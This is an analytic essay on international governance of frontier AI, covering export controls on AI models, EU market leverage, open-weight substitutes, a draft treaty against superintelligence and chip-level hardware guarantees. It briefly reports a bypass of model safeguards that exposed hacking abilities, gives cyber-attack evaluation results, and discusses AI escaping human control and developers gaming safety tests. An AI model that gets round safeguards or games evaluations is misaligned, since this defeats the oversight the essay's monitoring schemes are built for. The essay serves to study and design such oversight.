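A supplier can withdraw a model much faster than it can deprive a data centre of chips. Most customers never hold a copy of the weights, so they lose access when the developer cuts it off.

In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have controlled exports of both chips and models. It capped chip sales, gave eighteen close allies preferential treatment, and created a separate export category for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those that took more than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and BIS formally removed most of it, including the category for weights, in November 2026.

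BIS could still control a model without that rule. Under its regulations, it may send a company an "is-informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for particular items or customers. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, trace what happened when the Commerce Department used this power on Anthropic:

- On 12 June 2026 it told the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. This applied worldwide and also to foreigners living in the United States, since American law can treat the release of technology to a foreigner at home as an export. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone, Americans included.
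- On 26 June a further letter exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. Otherwise only approved US institutions could use it.
- On 1 July Anthropic restored international access to Fable, the more widely used model, with tighter safeguards.

The US government reportedly acted because a way around the models' safeguards gave users access to dangerous hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. If that report was right, the government had a serious reason to act quickly. However, Woodward and Rogoyski's account comes largely from lawyers and policy analysts, and the department published no criteria that outsiders could use to judge the decision.

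According to Woodward and Rogoyski, legal commentators saw this as the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running AI model. Earlier practice had generally not treated foreign use of American software over the internet as an export. The letter worked because the developer was in the United States and had to obey. Foreign governments had no formal part in the decision, though firms and public bodies in allied countries lost tools they were using, some in the middle of a task. They usually had no claim under their contracts. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

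The trusted-partner exemption suggests a milder way to use this power. If the G7 countries applied the idea to one another, each government could name hospitals, banks and security agencies that would keep access during a dispute, after checking their staff and security. The United States could then cut off other users in a country without cutting off these institutions. But Washington grants the exemption by letter and can withdraw it the same way. To protect a partner, an agreement would have to specify the grounds for removal and the notice period. It would also have to cover flaws in the model itself, because a trusted hospital could still be using a model whose safeguards have failed.

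The same power could interfere with safety testing abroad. An evaluator at a British or European institute is a foreign person, so under a letter like the one of 12 June, Anthropic would need a licence before letting that evaluator examine the model. A coalition whose members rely on testing one another's models should agree on an exception for evaluators in advance.

### The European market

The European Union makes neither the leading chips nor most of the leading models, but developers want to sell to its customers. The AI Act applies to any company that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established (Article 2). It also applies to foreign providers and users of AI systems if people use the systems' output in the EU. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

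Some of the Act's duties cover what happened before the sale. A developer of a general-purpose model needs a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and according to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the model was trained. The link to EU territory is still fairly clear, because a firm can avoid the duty by not offering its model there. The American chip rule, by contrast, can cover an operator that has never dealt with the United States.

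Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or for refusing information or access. The developer has a right to be heard and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

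Suppose a developer earns €60 billion a year, including €9 billion from the EU, where its profit margin is 20 per cent. The largest possible fine would be €1.8 billion, equal to its yearly profit there. If following the rules costs €200 million a year, the developer will follow them and stay. A small country with the same rules but only €90 million of sales would yield only €18 million in profit, so the developer would leave. State D in the earlier example is in this position, which is why it might want to join a larger market's rules, though it would then have less say over what they contain.

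Developers can also keep particular products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. When a developer withholds a model, Europeans can't use it but can still be attacked with it from abroad, so market access gives the most leverage when the developer stays. A developer that runs a safety evaluation for the Commission has also done most of the evaluation needed for customers elsewhere, because it usually sells them the same model.

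This leverage is weaker against the developer's home government. The Commission can fine Anthropic for withholding access to a model, but it can't grant Anthropic an American export licence. If European and American rules conflict, the company might satisfy both by withdrawing the model from Europe, which would leave its European customers without it.

### Open-weight models and other substitutes

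A state that fears losing access can look for another supplier or build its own. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the cheapest option. Once a hospital, for example, is running a copy on its own machines, no outsider can switch it off.

The best of them were still clearly behind on hacking in the summer of 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American assessment, published on 23 July, of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table compares Kimi K3 with leading closed models.

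| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control of a program through a known flaw, 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The evaluators had turned off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less from them on these tasks. The gap may also be smaller in other work. Kimi K3 improved on the best earlier open-weight model, scoring 32 per cent against 24 on the test of exploiting flaws. It might be good enough for a defender who only needs to find common weaknesses, but a defender facing an attacker with the best closed model would be at a disadvantage.

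Running an open model still takes hardware. Kimi K3's weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters. At one byte each, they fill the memory of 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and handling users' requests takes more. Compression can reduce the memory needed, but a state without enough chips can't use the model at full strength. A state that relies on the model may also be replacing dependence on the United States with dependence on China. The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing their next models, and the copies already abroad would gradually become outdated.

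Withholding access can also reduce safety. If a coalition withholds a closed model to make a country regulate better, that country may switch to a model that the coalition can't monitor or recall, such as Kimi K3. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, and users can remove them from a downloaded copy. Each time suppliers withhold access, more customers will prepare to do without them.

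Governments did the same with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal from its GPS satellites until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo and China built BeiDou, while Russia revived its own system, GLONASS. Frontier AI is harder to duplicate because the cost of matching the leading models keeps rising. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country that matched the leaders today would need between 8 and 43 times as much money to keep up three years later.

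In December 2026 eight companies, including ASML, Airbus and Siemens, formed a coalition to reduce Europe's dependence on the United States and China. *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (IO+, 2026) reports that the accompanying summit presented thirty projects worth just over €3 billion in total. By comparison, American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025. The European projects could secure some computing capacity and specialised models, but they won't replace American frontier AI.

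Europe has leverage through one product that everyone else needs, the most advanced machines for printing chips. The Dutch company ASML makes them, but the Netherlands doesn't fully control who can buy them, because the United States, an ally, also influences their sale. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would further restrict ASML's sales and servicing of some machines in China, and the Dutch and French governments strongly oppose it.

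### Consent under dependence

If a state accepts a coalition's rules because it can't do without the coalition's chips, its acceptance still counts as consent under treaty law. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained by the threat or use of force in breach of the UN Charter. At the conference that finalised the Convention in 1968 and 1969, nineteen states wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure. Western governments feared that this would make too many treaties open to challenge, and the conference settled for a declaration condemning such pressure. That outcome and the Nicaragua judgment give a supplier considerable freedom to bargain.

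A bargain can be legally valid and still leave a government little real choice. The French outlet Mediapart thinks Pax Silica leaves little. In an article published in Spanish by infoLibre as *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, it calls the EU's accession an advanced form of vassalage, in which the United States secures everything from raw materials to paying customers. The EU signed while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, which seems to support this view, but member states had given their preliminary agreement in early June, before the suspension, and the declaration is not binding. Europe was also already dependent before Pax Silica.

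Erez Askal, who heads Israel's National AI Directorate, takes the opposite view. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* quotes him as saying that countries build technological sovereignty through "Collaborative Sovereignty" and alliances. Through an alliance, a member can get technology it could not make and, under a plan like Belfield's, some assurance that other buyers are following safety rules too. It would have had to give up some freedom to get these from any supplier.

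A rough calculation shows why a government might join a coalition and still pay for a substitute for the technology it supplies. Suppose access is worth 10 units a year to a state, following the coalition's rules costs 3, and a sudden cut-off would cost 20. Joining is worthwhile as long as the annual chance of a cut-off is below 35 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance, the state should join and also spend up to 2 units a year on a substitute that would prevent the loss. As the state's hospitals and banks come to rely on the technology, a cut-off would cost more, and the supplier could demand more.

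Singapore's experience shows how quickly the terms of access can change. On the day it signed the San Francisco Declaration, BIS issued the rule on remote access, which also made Singapore one of five countries that need licences for advanced chips because of the risk of diversion, along with Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. A recipient with an American headquarters or parent is exempt if its supplier reports the shipments, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean one can. Membership of the coalition did not give Singaporean firms the same treatment as American ones, even in Singapore, though Washington may have had good evidence of smuggling and a licence requirement is not a ban.

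Consent means more when a government knows the terms it is accepting and can expect the supplier to keep to them. The arrangements differ a good deal on both points.

| Arrangement | Published terms | Notice before they take effect | Limits on the party with leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement (proposed) | The agency's safeguards | Not specified | Suppliers must meet the same safeguards |
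| US chip rule, November 2026 | Yes | Four days; 90 for existing data-centre services | US courts might narrow it |
| US letter on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | No criteria | None | None agreed with foreign governments |
| EU AI Act | Yes | One year before the duties on general-purpose models applied; two before the Commission could fine their developers | European firms face the same rules; developers can go to court |

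The AI Act does best here, partly because the EU passed it as ordinary legislation and partly because the EU had less need to act quickly. A government that learns of a dangerous flaw in a model can't give a year's notice, but it could commit to publishing which kinds of danger justify a cut-off, giving allies its reasons afterwards and restoring access once the developer has fixed the flaw. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of access for this reason. A coalition could go further and require several members to approve any suspension longer than, say, two weeks.

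The United States would give up some of its own sovereignty by accepting such a limit, and it would probably insist on an exception for national security. That exception would cover most of the cases that worry its allies. Europe decided to build Galileo after decades of alliance with the United States, and a written guarantee might not have changed that decision.

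## Inspection of states and action against those outside an agreement

A government that needs foreign chips may promise to regulate frontier AI in return, and its suppliers then have to check whether it keeps the promise. Foreign officials can't enter its data centres without its consent, so a binding agreement has to secure that consent in advance. The agreement also has to deal with states that never consent. Governments have faced both problems with nuclear weapons for more than fifty years.

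### What nuclear inspectors may see

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has about 190 parties. It recognises the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires them to sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each of these states then reports all its nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors visit the declared sites, measure the material, and leave seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved it between visits.

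These agreements worked poorly against a state that hid a whole programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been working on a bomb at undeclared sites. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can accept in addition to its safeguards agreement. The state must then report more, including uranium mines, some research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples to look for traces of undeclared material. The state may still shield commercial secrets during a visit and reject individual inspectors. Roughly 140 states have a protocol in force, but Brazil and Argentina, which both enrich uranium, do not.

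The five nuclear-weapon states have given up much less. Each has offered the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, and the agency may choose some of them to inspect.

If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council. The agency can withdraw its technical help, but only the Council can order sanctions or authorise force, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto either.

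A state can also withdraw from the NPT under Article X, on three months' notice, if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the Security Council but doesn't need anyone's approval. Its safeguards agreement ends when it leaves, and the treaty doesn't require it to return equipment it bought as a member.

### How North Korea left

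North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. The inspectors' measurements suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA asked to see two undeclared sites, and North Korea refused. In March 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors.

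That deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003. It claimed it had to give only one more day's notice, because the rest of the notice period had run in 1993. NPT members have never agreed whether the withdrawal was valid.

The IAEA's board referred North Korea's case to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test.

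Inspectors had found the problem thirteen years before that test, but the other members had no agreed response. A coalition governing frontier AI could have far less time to respond. A state that already had 100,000 chips, each running at 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, as assumed earlier, could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs in about 29 days. It could give notice under a clause like Article X and finish training its model before the three-month notice period ended.

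### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation, offer a treaty text meant to close these gaps. They want a halt, possibly lasting decades, to work towards AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, because they expect such AI to escape human control and perhaps cause human extinction. They call the text illustrative and its numbers guesses, and acknowledge that they are not experts in international law.

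The United States and China would lead the coalition. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would coordinate the inspections, and either country could veto its decisions. The table lists the main provisions, with computing capacity given in Nvidia H100 chips.

| Provision | What the draft requires | What a member gives up |
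|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | A ban above 10²⁴ FLOPs, or above 10²³ for further training of an existing model | The choice to allow such training, even by its own government |
| Medium training runs | From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOPs, advance disclosure of code and data, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site | The final decision on domestic projects |
| Small training runs | Nothing below 10²² FLOPs | Nothing |
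| Chip registration | Declaration within 120 days of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents; an updated register every 90 days; approval for transfers | Secrecy about its computing capacity, and freedom to move chips |
| Data centres | Continuous monitoring; chips switched off if monitoring gives too little assurance | Control over who enters and whether the machines run |
| Chip production | Monitoring from fabrication onwards; a halt at plants without it; sales to non-members normally refused | Much of its industrial and export policy for chips |
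| Research | A ban or supervision for work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, or chips more efficient | Part of its science policy, and some of its citizens' freedom to publish and choose their work |
| Disputes | A reply within 36 hours and an explanation within five days; the Council rules on violations | The right to judge its own compliance |
| Withdrawal | Twelve months' notice; removal or disabling of large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | The option of leaving with its AI industry intact |
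| Unsanctioned projects | Members may act against them, by force as a last resort | The right to retaliate when another member does so on its territory |

The training limit is a hundredth of the lowest threshold in Stauffacher's treaty, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times the limit to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly because developers keep finding ways to use less compute. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOPs to train would take less than 10²², and anyone could train it without telling the inspectors.

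The research ban is meant to stop that decline, and it would affect ordinary life the most. Officials could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work and live, and place auditors in organisations. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned work. Since 1946, the United States has treated some nuclear knowledge as secret from the moment anyone produces it, but its Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is compatible with free speech.

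The limit of 16 chips is also low. The American rule on remote access applies only from about 47 times that capacity. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOPs in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Military computing would be covered, whereas much of the radio and aviation treaties does not apply to military activity, though foreign inspectors could have less access to sensitive sites.

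Article IV of the draft requires approval for medium training runs, but the commentary describes only a duty to report them. The difference matters to countries like the Netherlands because, under the article, a Dutch university that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOPs would need permission from two foreign governments, and either could refuse.

The United States and China would face weaker checks themselves. A suspected member must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's call for a "challenge inspection", but the Council can make that call only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, handles this better because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote against it, and the accused state has no vote. Under the AI draft, the two governments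 would have to rely more on routine monitoring of declared sites, whistleblowers and their own spies.

The two could also amend the treaty for every member. An amendment takes effect when the Council agrees, whether or not other members accept it, so a state that joined would be consenting to rules it had not seen. A member could leave, but only after giving up its large chip clusters. The United States has by far the most compute, so it would have the most to give up and would be the hardest member to hold to that requirement.

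Taiwan might be unable to join a UN agency, but the IAEA already inspects its nuclear sites under an arrangement with Taiwan and the United States. In their draft, Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

The draft agreement would let existing models keep running. In August 2025 it was reasonable to think that these models could do little to advance AI research by themselves. If a model can do much of that research, inspectors also have to check what people use it for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder and more invasive than checking for new training runs. In a 2026 conference version of their paper, they also list the risks that inspections leak sensitive information and that the agreement opens paths to authoritarian rule. They accept these risks because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

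### Clubs, limits and monopolies

No government has come close to accepting inspections like these for AI, and the strongest states may never accept them. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares this kind of verified restriction with two alternatives, non-proliferation and an international monopoly.

Non-proliferation would keep advanced AI among a few states, which would agree on how to use it and share some of its benefits with the rest. It would require little of the leading powers, so they are more likely to support it. Inspectors could mostly track goods across borders, which is less intrusive than watching what happens inside a country. The excluded states would give up the most. Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation could be enough if the incentive to take risks falls as AI improves. That happened with nuclear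 weapons once each superpower could retaliate after an attack, because extra warheads then added little. If the incentive stays high, the few states with advanced AI will keep taking risks until something goes badly wrong.

Verified restrictions would address that danger by limiting the leading states too. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention is not a clear case because its leading members already had nuclear weapons as a substitute. It also has no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it flagrantly. Secrecy makes verified restrictions on AI harder still. Letting foreigners count a state's warheads does not make the warheads less effective, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once others know what it is.

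The best counterexample is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range land-based missiles. It shows that great powers have accepted foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Each country let the other's inspectors watch the gates of a missile factory for years, weighing and sometimes x-raying vehicles as they left. But the inspectors could not go into the factories. Both countries also kept missiles on ships and aircraft that could serve many of the same purposes, which is consistent with the claim about substitutes.

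An international monopoly would give one organisation exclusive control of the most advanced AI. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it could be monitored less invasively but might erode national sovereignty. The reasoning goes back to the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, in which advisers to the US government proposed an international authority to own uranium mines and run the dangerous nuclear plants. If only the authority may run an enrichment plant, an inspector who finds one run by anyone else has found a violation, whatever the owner intends. With AI, inspectors could look for large unauthorised data centres and spend less time on code, training data and interviews. In exchange, each state would lose the right to develop frontier AI. The American plan based on the report would also have removed the veto over punishments, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

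A recent proposal would centralise compute in a similar way. An international organisation would gather most frontier compute at a few guarded sites, beginning with existing data centres. All research above a set threshold would have to take place there. If a member broke the rules, the organisation could cut its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to general computing power. Members could also act against the organisation. A minority of perhaps 30 per cent could switch off computing sites, and in an extreme case a single state could bomb one, so the sites would be far from cities.

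Members would still face extensive monitoring under this version. The organisation would watch all exchanges between AI systems and the outside world, so if a health ministry used a model to plan hospital services, foreign officials could follow the work. It would also have to search for hidden chips. The low voting threshold would let 12 of 40 equal members stop a reckless project, but it would also let them shut down computing that other countries' hospitals needed.

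The proposal models its strong executive on that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries set up in the early 1950s to integrate the industries that had supplied their wars. The Community regulated production and prices, while firms and governments kept their mines and steelworks. A compute organisation would take over much more from states that are still rivals.

### Coercing a state that never joined

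Suppose A, C and D from the earlier example join an agreement like the superintelligence draft, but B, which hosts the data centre, refuses. B takes over the building and starts a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs on 1,000 chips. At the speed assumed above, the run will take about two months.

In a post on states outside the agreement, MIRI recommends first making membership attractive by offering access to the coalition's computing clusters and help for poorer countries. If B still refuses to join, members would ban its AI services and deny it chips and chipmaking equipment. The Nicaragua judgment gives members a fairly strong legal basis for these measures, as long as they break no trade treaty. B's existing chips would gradually wear out, but not within two months.

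MIRI also wants researchers who move to such a state to risk arrest. A could make the work a crime for its own citizens wherever they live, but it could not have them arrested until they travelled to a country willing to detain them.

In addition to trade and diplomatic measures, Article XII of the draft permits "protective actions", which include military strikes, seizing chips and sabotage by hacking. These must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies, members must first try other means, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. Members may not use an action to seize territory or change a government, and they must publish their reasons. But a member may act alone on "credible evidence", and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. Since the Council decides by consensus, it is unlikely to rule against either the United States or China.

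The draft bases this power on the right of self-defence, which Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every state, and that the threat could develop too quickly for states to wait. They also think openly threatening force would deter projects like B's, and that written conditions would make the power harder to abuse.

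Most international lawyers would probably reject this argument in B's case. The Charter prohibits force between states, and training a model is not an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may act first against an imminent attack, but the traditional test, which dates from a British raid on the American steamer Caroline in 1837, requires the necessity to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". B has not decided to attack anyone. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

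The draft avoids the question of B's intentions by presuming, in Article II, that unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence. Members can accept that presumption, but their treaty can't impose it on B. They also can't legalise a strike by agreeing that it isn't aggression, because a state's obligations under the UN Charter override its other treaties (Article 103).

Another argument applies even without an attack. If B's model might kill people everywhere, B is risking the lives of people who had no say, so the project is no longer a purely domestic matter. The law partly supports this. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate foreign states' rights. D could build on that duty to demand information and precautions. If B broke a legal duty owed to D, D could suspend some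 of its own obligations to B, but it could not use force.

The moral case for a strike is stronger than the legal one. Scher and colleagues point to experts who put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and governments refuse far smaller risks from nuclear plants. If B's project carried anything like that risk, it would be hard to tell D to wait for an armed attack. But those estimates cover advanced AI in general. Suppose a strike on B raised the chance of a nuclear war by 2 percentage points, and such a war would kill 5 billion people, for an expected loss of 100 million lives. With 8 billion people alive, the strike would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points for the expected lives saved to exceed the expected deaths. Nobody can measure such a reduction for a single training run, and B's is smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-V3.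 The state that wanted to attack would also make the estimate. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

Force can also make the danger worse. B might retaliate against data centres in A, or have a nuclear-armed ally. After the 1981 bombing, Iraq secretly tried to build a nuclear weapon, and B could similarly spread its chips over many small sites. MIRI recognises that if members are unsure whether they can stop an outside project, they may abandon the agreement and join the race.

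MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how to deal with states that defy such rules. North Korea has nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions. In Iran, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel wrecked centrifuges in 2010. The sabotage may have delayed Iran's nuclear program, but the United States and Israel still bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

The lawful way to use force against B would be through the Security Council, which can act against a threat to peace before any attack. In 2004 it ordered every state to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. A coalition led by the United States and China would hold two of the five vetoes but would still need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia.

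A safer treaty would therefore let members withhold chips and services on their own authority but require the Council's approval for force unless an armed attack was under way or imminent. If Russia vetoed the resolution, B could finish its training run. Scher and colleagues would find that unacceptable because they wrote the draft on the premise that nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once.

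## Rules built into AI chips

If state B takes over a data centre and starts a forbidden training run, a coalition can deny it new chips, which will have little effect for months, or use force, which is probably unlawful. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explores hardware that could prevent the run from starting by making the chips unable to perform it. The hardware, called flexHEG, would let a chip's owner prove how the chip is used. It could also enforce a ruleset, meaning machine-readable limits on the calculations a chip will run. The study is one of three commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder, based on an idea by David Dalrymple.

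### A processor beside the AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main parts of the design. A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, and reads the data and instructions that pass in either direction. A sealed enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor. If somebody tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secret keys inside and can permanently disable the chip.

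The guarantee processor needs those keys to sign receipts, which record what data its chip handled and how much calculation that took. Only a processor that holds the key can produce a signature, but anyone can check it. The processors then combine their receipts. If three groups of chips contribute 4 × 10²³, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²³ FLOPs to a model, the combined receipt can show that training took less than 10²⁴ FLOPs, the limit in the draft superintelligence treaty, without revealing the exact total or anything about the model's design.

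The processors have to avoid counting the same work twice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a chip that performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the first chip added the returning total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would report 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. Each processor would therefore keep a separate tally for every chip that contributed. For a million chips, the list would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that chips exchange during training.

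Receipts can also show what an owner has not done. Suppose a data centre's chips could have done 100 units of work in a month. If the receipts show that 60 units went to serving customers, 25 went to weather simulation and 15 sat idle, the chips had no capacity left for a secret training run.

In the earlier example, D could use flexHEG to check whether the firm's model helps people break into banks, even if A forbade the firm to show D the weights. D would send an encrypted test to the data centre in B, and the chips would run it and release only the score, so D would not see the weights. The firm would not see the questions, so it could not train the model to answer them. According to Petrie and colleagues, a prototype of this kind of test runs on existing security hardware.

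A guarantee processor can check a calculation but not what people do with the result. A search for flaws in a bank's software looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. It is also hard to define a model's safety precisely enough to build an automatic test that a determined developer couldn't game. Some rules avoid the problem. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring developers to use a set amount of compute to supervise each model they deploy, but letting them choose the method.

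### A chip that rivals could trust

China and the United States are each unlikely to rely on a security processor that only the other has examined. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and a flaw in a physical seal could be even harder to spot.

Rival governments could review an existing design together, which would be quickest, or create a new one and justify each choice to one another. If they can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Other countries could trust this arrangement as long as they believed the blocs weren't colluding. Aarne and Petrie think it would be tolerable for this to raise the security overhead from, say, 5 per cent to 10 per cent.

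The coalition would also have to monitor the factories. Under the proposal, each major bloc would keep a representative on site, and someone other than the manufacturer would test the guarantee processors. Inspectors would examine about one in a thousand finished devices in detail. If 1,000 devices had been compromised, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). State C, which makes the chips, would therefore have to admit foreign officials to its most valuable factories.

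Dalrymple originally imagined chips so secure that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could be trusted that far, so they expect a register of chips and occasional on-site inspection. The hardware would still reduce how much inspectors need to see, because they could check a seal without looking at anyone's code.

### Leaving an agreement and rewriting it

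In a verification agreement, chips would produce proofs of how their owners use them but would still run any calculation. Members would agree on limits and use the proofs to show one another that they were complying. Any government could in practice leave at once, but the others would notice that its proofs had stopped and could then impose sanctions or abandon the limits too. Petrie and colleagues argue that governments would gain no coercive power they didn't already have.

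In a ruleset agreement, the chips would block forbidden calculations and accept new rules only with signatures from all or most members, so no member could change the rules alone, even on its own chips. If B seized the data centre, the chips would still block a run above the limit. A state that can make its own chips could leave gradually by producing them without guarantee processors, which would give the others time to react. A state that imports its chips, like B, could not leave this way.

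Rules built into chips constrain a government more than an ordinary treaty does, because a government can break a treaty and accept the consequences. Petrie and colleagues concede that states might see a binding international ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty. The reasoning of the Nicaragua judgment implies that a state exercises its sovereignty when it freely accepts such a limit. This argument is weaker if a later government lawfully withdraws and the chips keep enforcing rules that no longer bind it. A ruleset agreement should therefore specify what happens to the chips of a member that leaves.

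A possible compromise is a binding commitment, in which a government or firm locks its own chips to a rule for a fixed period and proves to others that it can't undo this. Two rivals might each commit for six months and promise to renew a month before the end, so that a failure to renew would give the other side a month's warning. Neither would have to let anyone else write rules for its chips. I expect rivals would accept this well before a shared ruleset, although it protects them only until the next expiry date.

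### Who can change the rules

A ruleset has to change as AI does, so the members would send out updates. Each government would sign an update with its own secret key. The guarantee processor, with the matching public keys built in at the factory, would install the update if it had enough valid signatures.

Aarne and Petrie's basic version requires signatures from every member of a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs. Each approver has a veto, so it can block rules written to harm it. But new restrictions then need the consent of even the approver most willing to take risks. Smaller states could share one approver's seat, though they would first have to agree among themselves.

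The alternative to unanimity is a supermajority. If five governments each have an independent 90 per cent chance of approving an update, all five approve it 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). At least four approve it 92 per cent of the time, because this includes the five cases in which exactly one government refuses (0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1).

Real governments don't decide independently, and some rules hurt one of them more than the rest. If one of the five has only an even chance of approving, an update passes 33 per cent of the time when approval must be unanimous and 80 per cent of the time when four votes are enough. Much of the gain now comes from outvoting the reluctant government. The other four could, for example, slow down a type of chip that it uses more than they do. Blocking a four-of-five vote takes two refusals, so the reluctant government would need one ally to stop them. (Aarne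 and Petrie's formula for a blocking share, *n* − *k* where *k* of *n* votes must approve, is one vote too low.) Major states would probably demand enough votes to block updates on their own, which would restore the veto.

Owners might not install a stricter ruleset voluntarily, so each update would expire after a period such as three months, and a chip without a valid update would lock. If the approvers couldn't agree on the next update, everyone's chips would lock. With the original 0.9 chance that each approver agrees, four quarterly updates in a row would all pass only 12 per cent of the time if all five approvers had to agree, compared with 71 per cent if four were enough. An approver could threaten to let the chips lock unless it got concessions.

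To prevent this, extending the existing rules could require fewer approvers. In the example, three of the five would agree to an extension 99 per cent of the time. But if there were only three approvers and an extension needed two, any two could refuse it to put pressure on the third. If extensions were too easy, a state that had agreed to stricter rules might secretly keep some chips on the old ones.

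With a baseline ruleset, chips would return to a simple set of permissions after a failed vote instead of locking. They might run any calculation in a small cluster, as well as specified models that the approvers had already judged safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights. It would keep a hospital's models running through a dispute between governments. But mistakes in the baseline would be hard to correct because nobody could reliably update it, and states with leading laboratories would refuse to be stuck at this level indefinitely.

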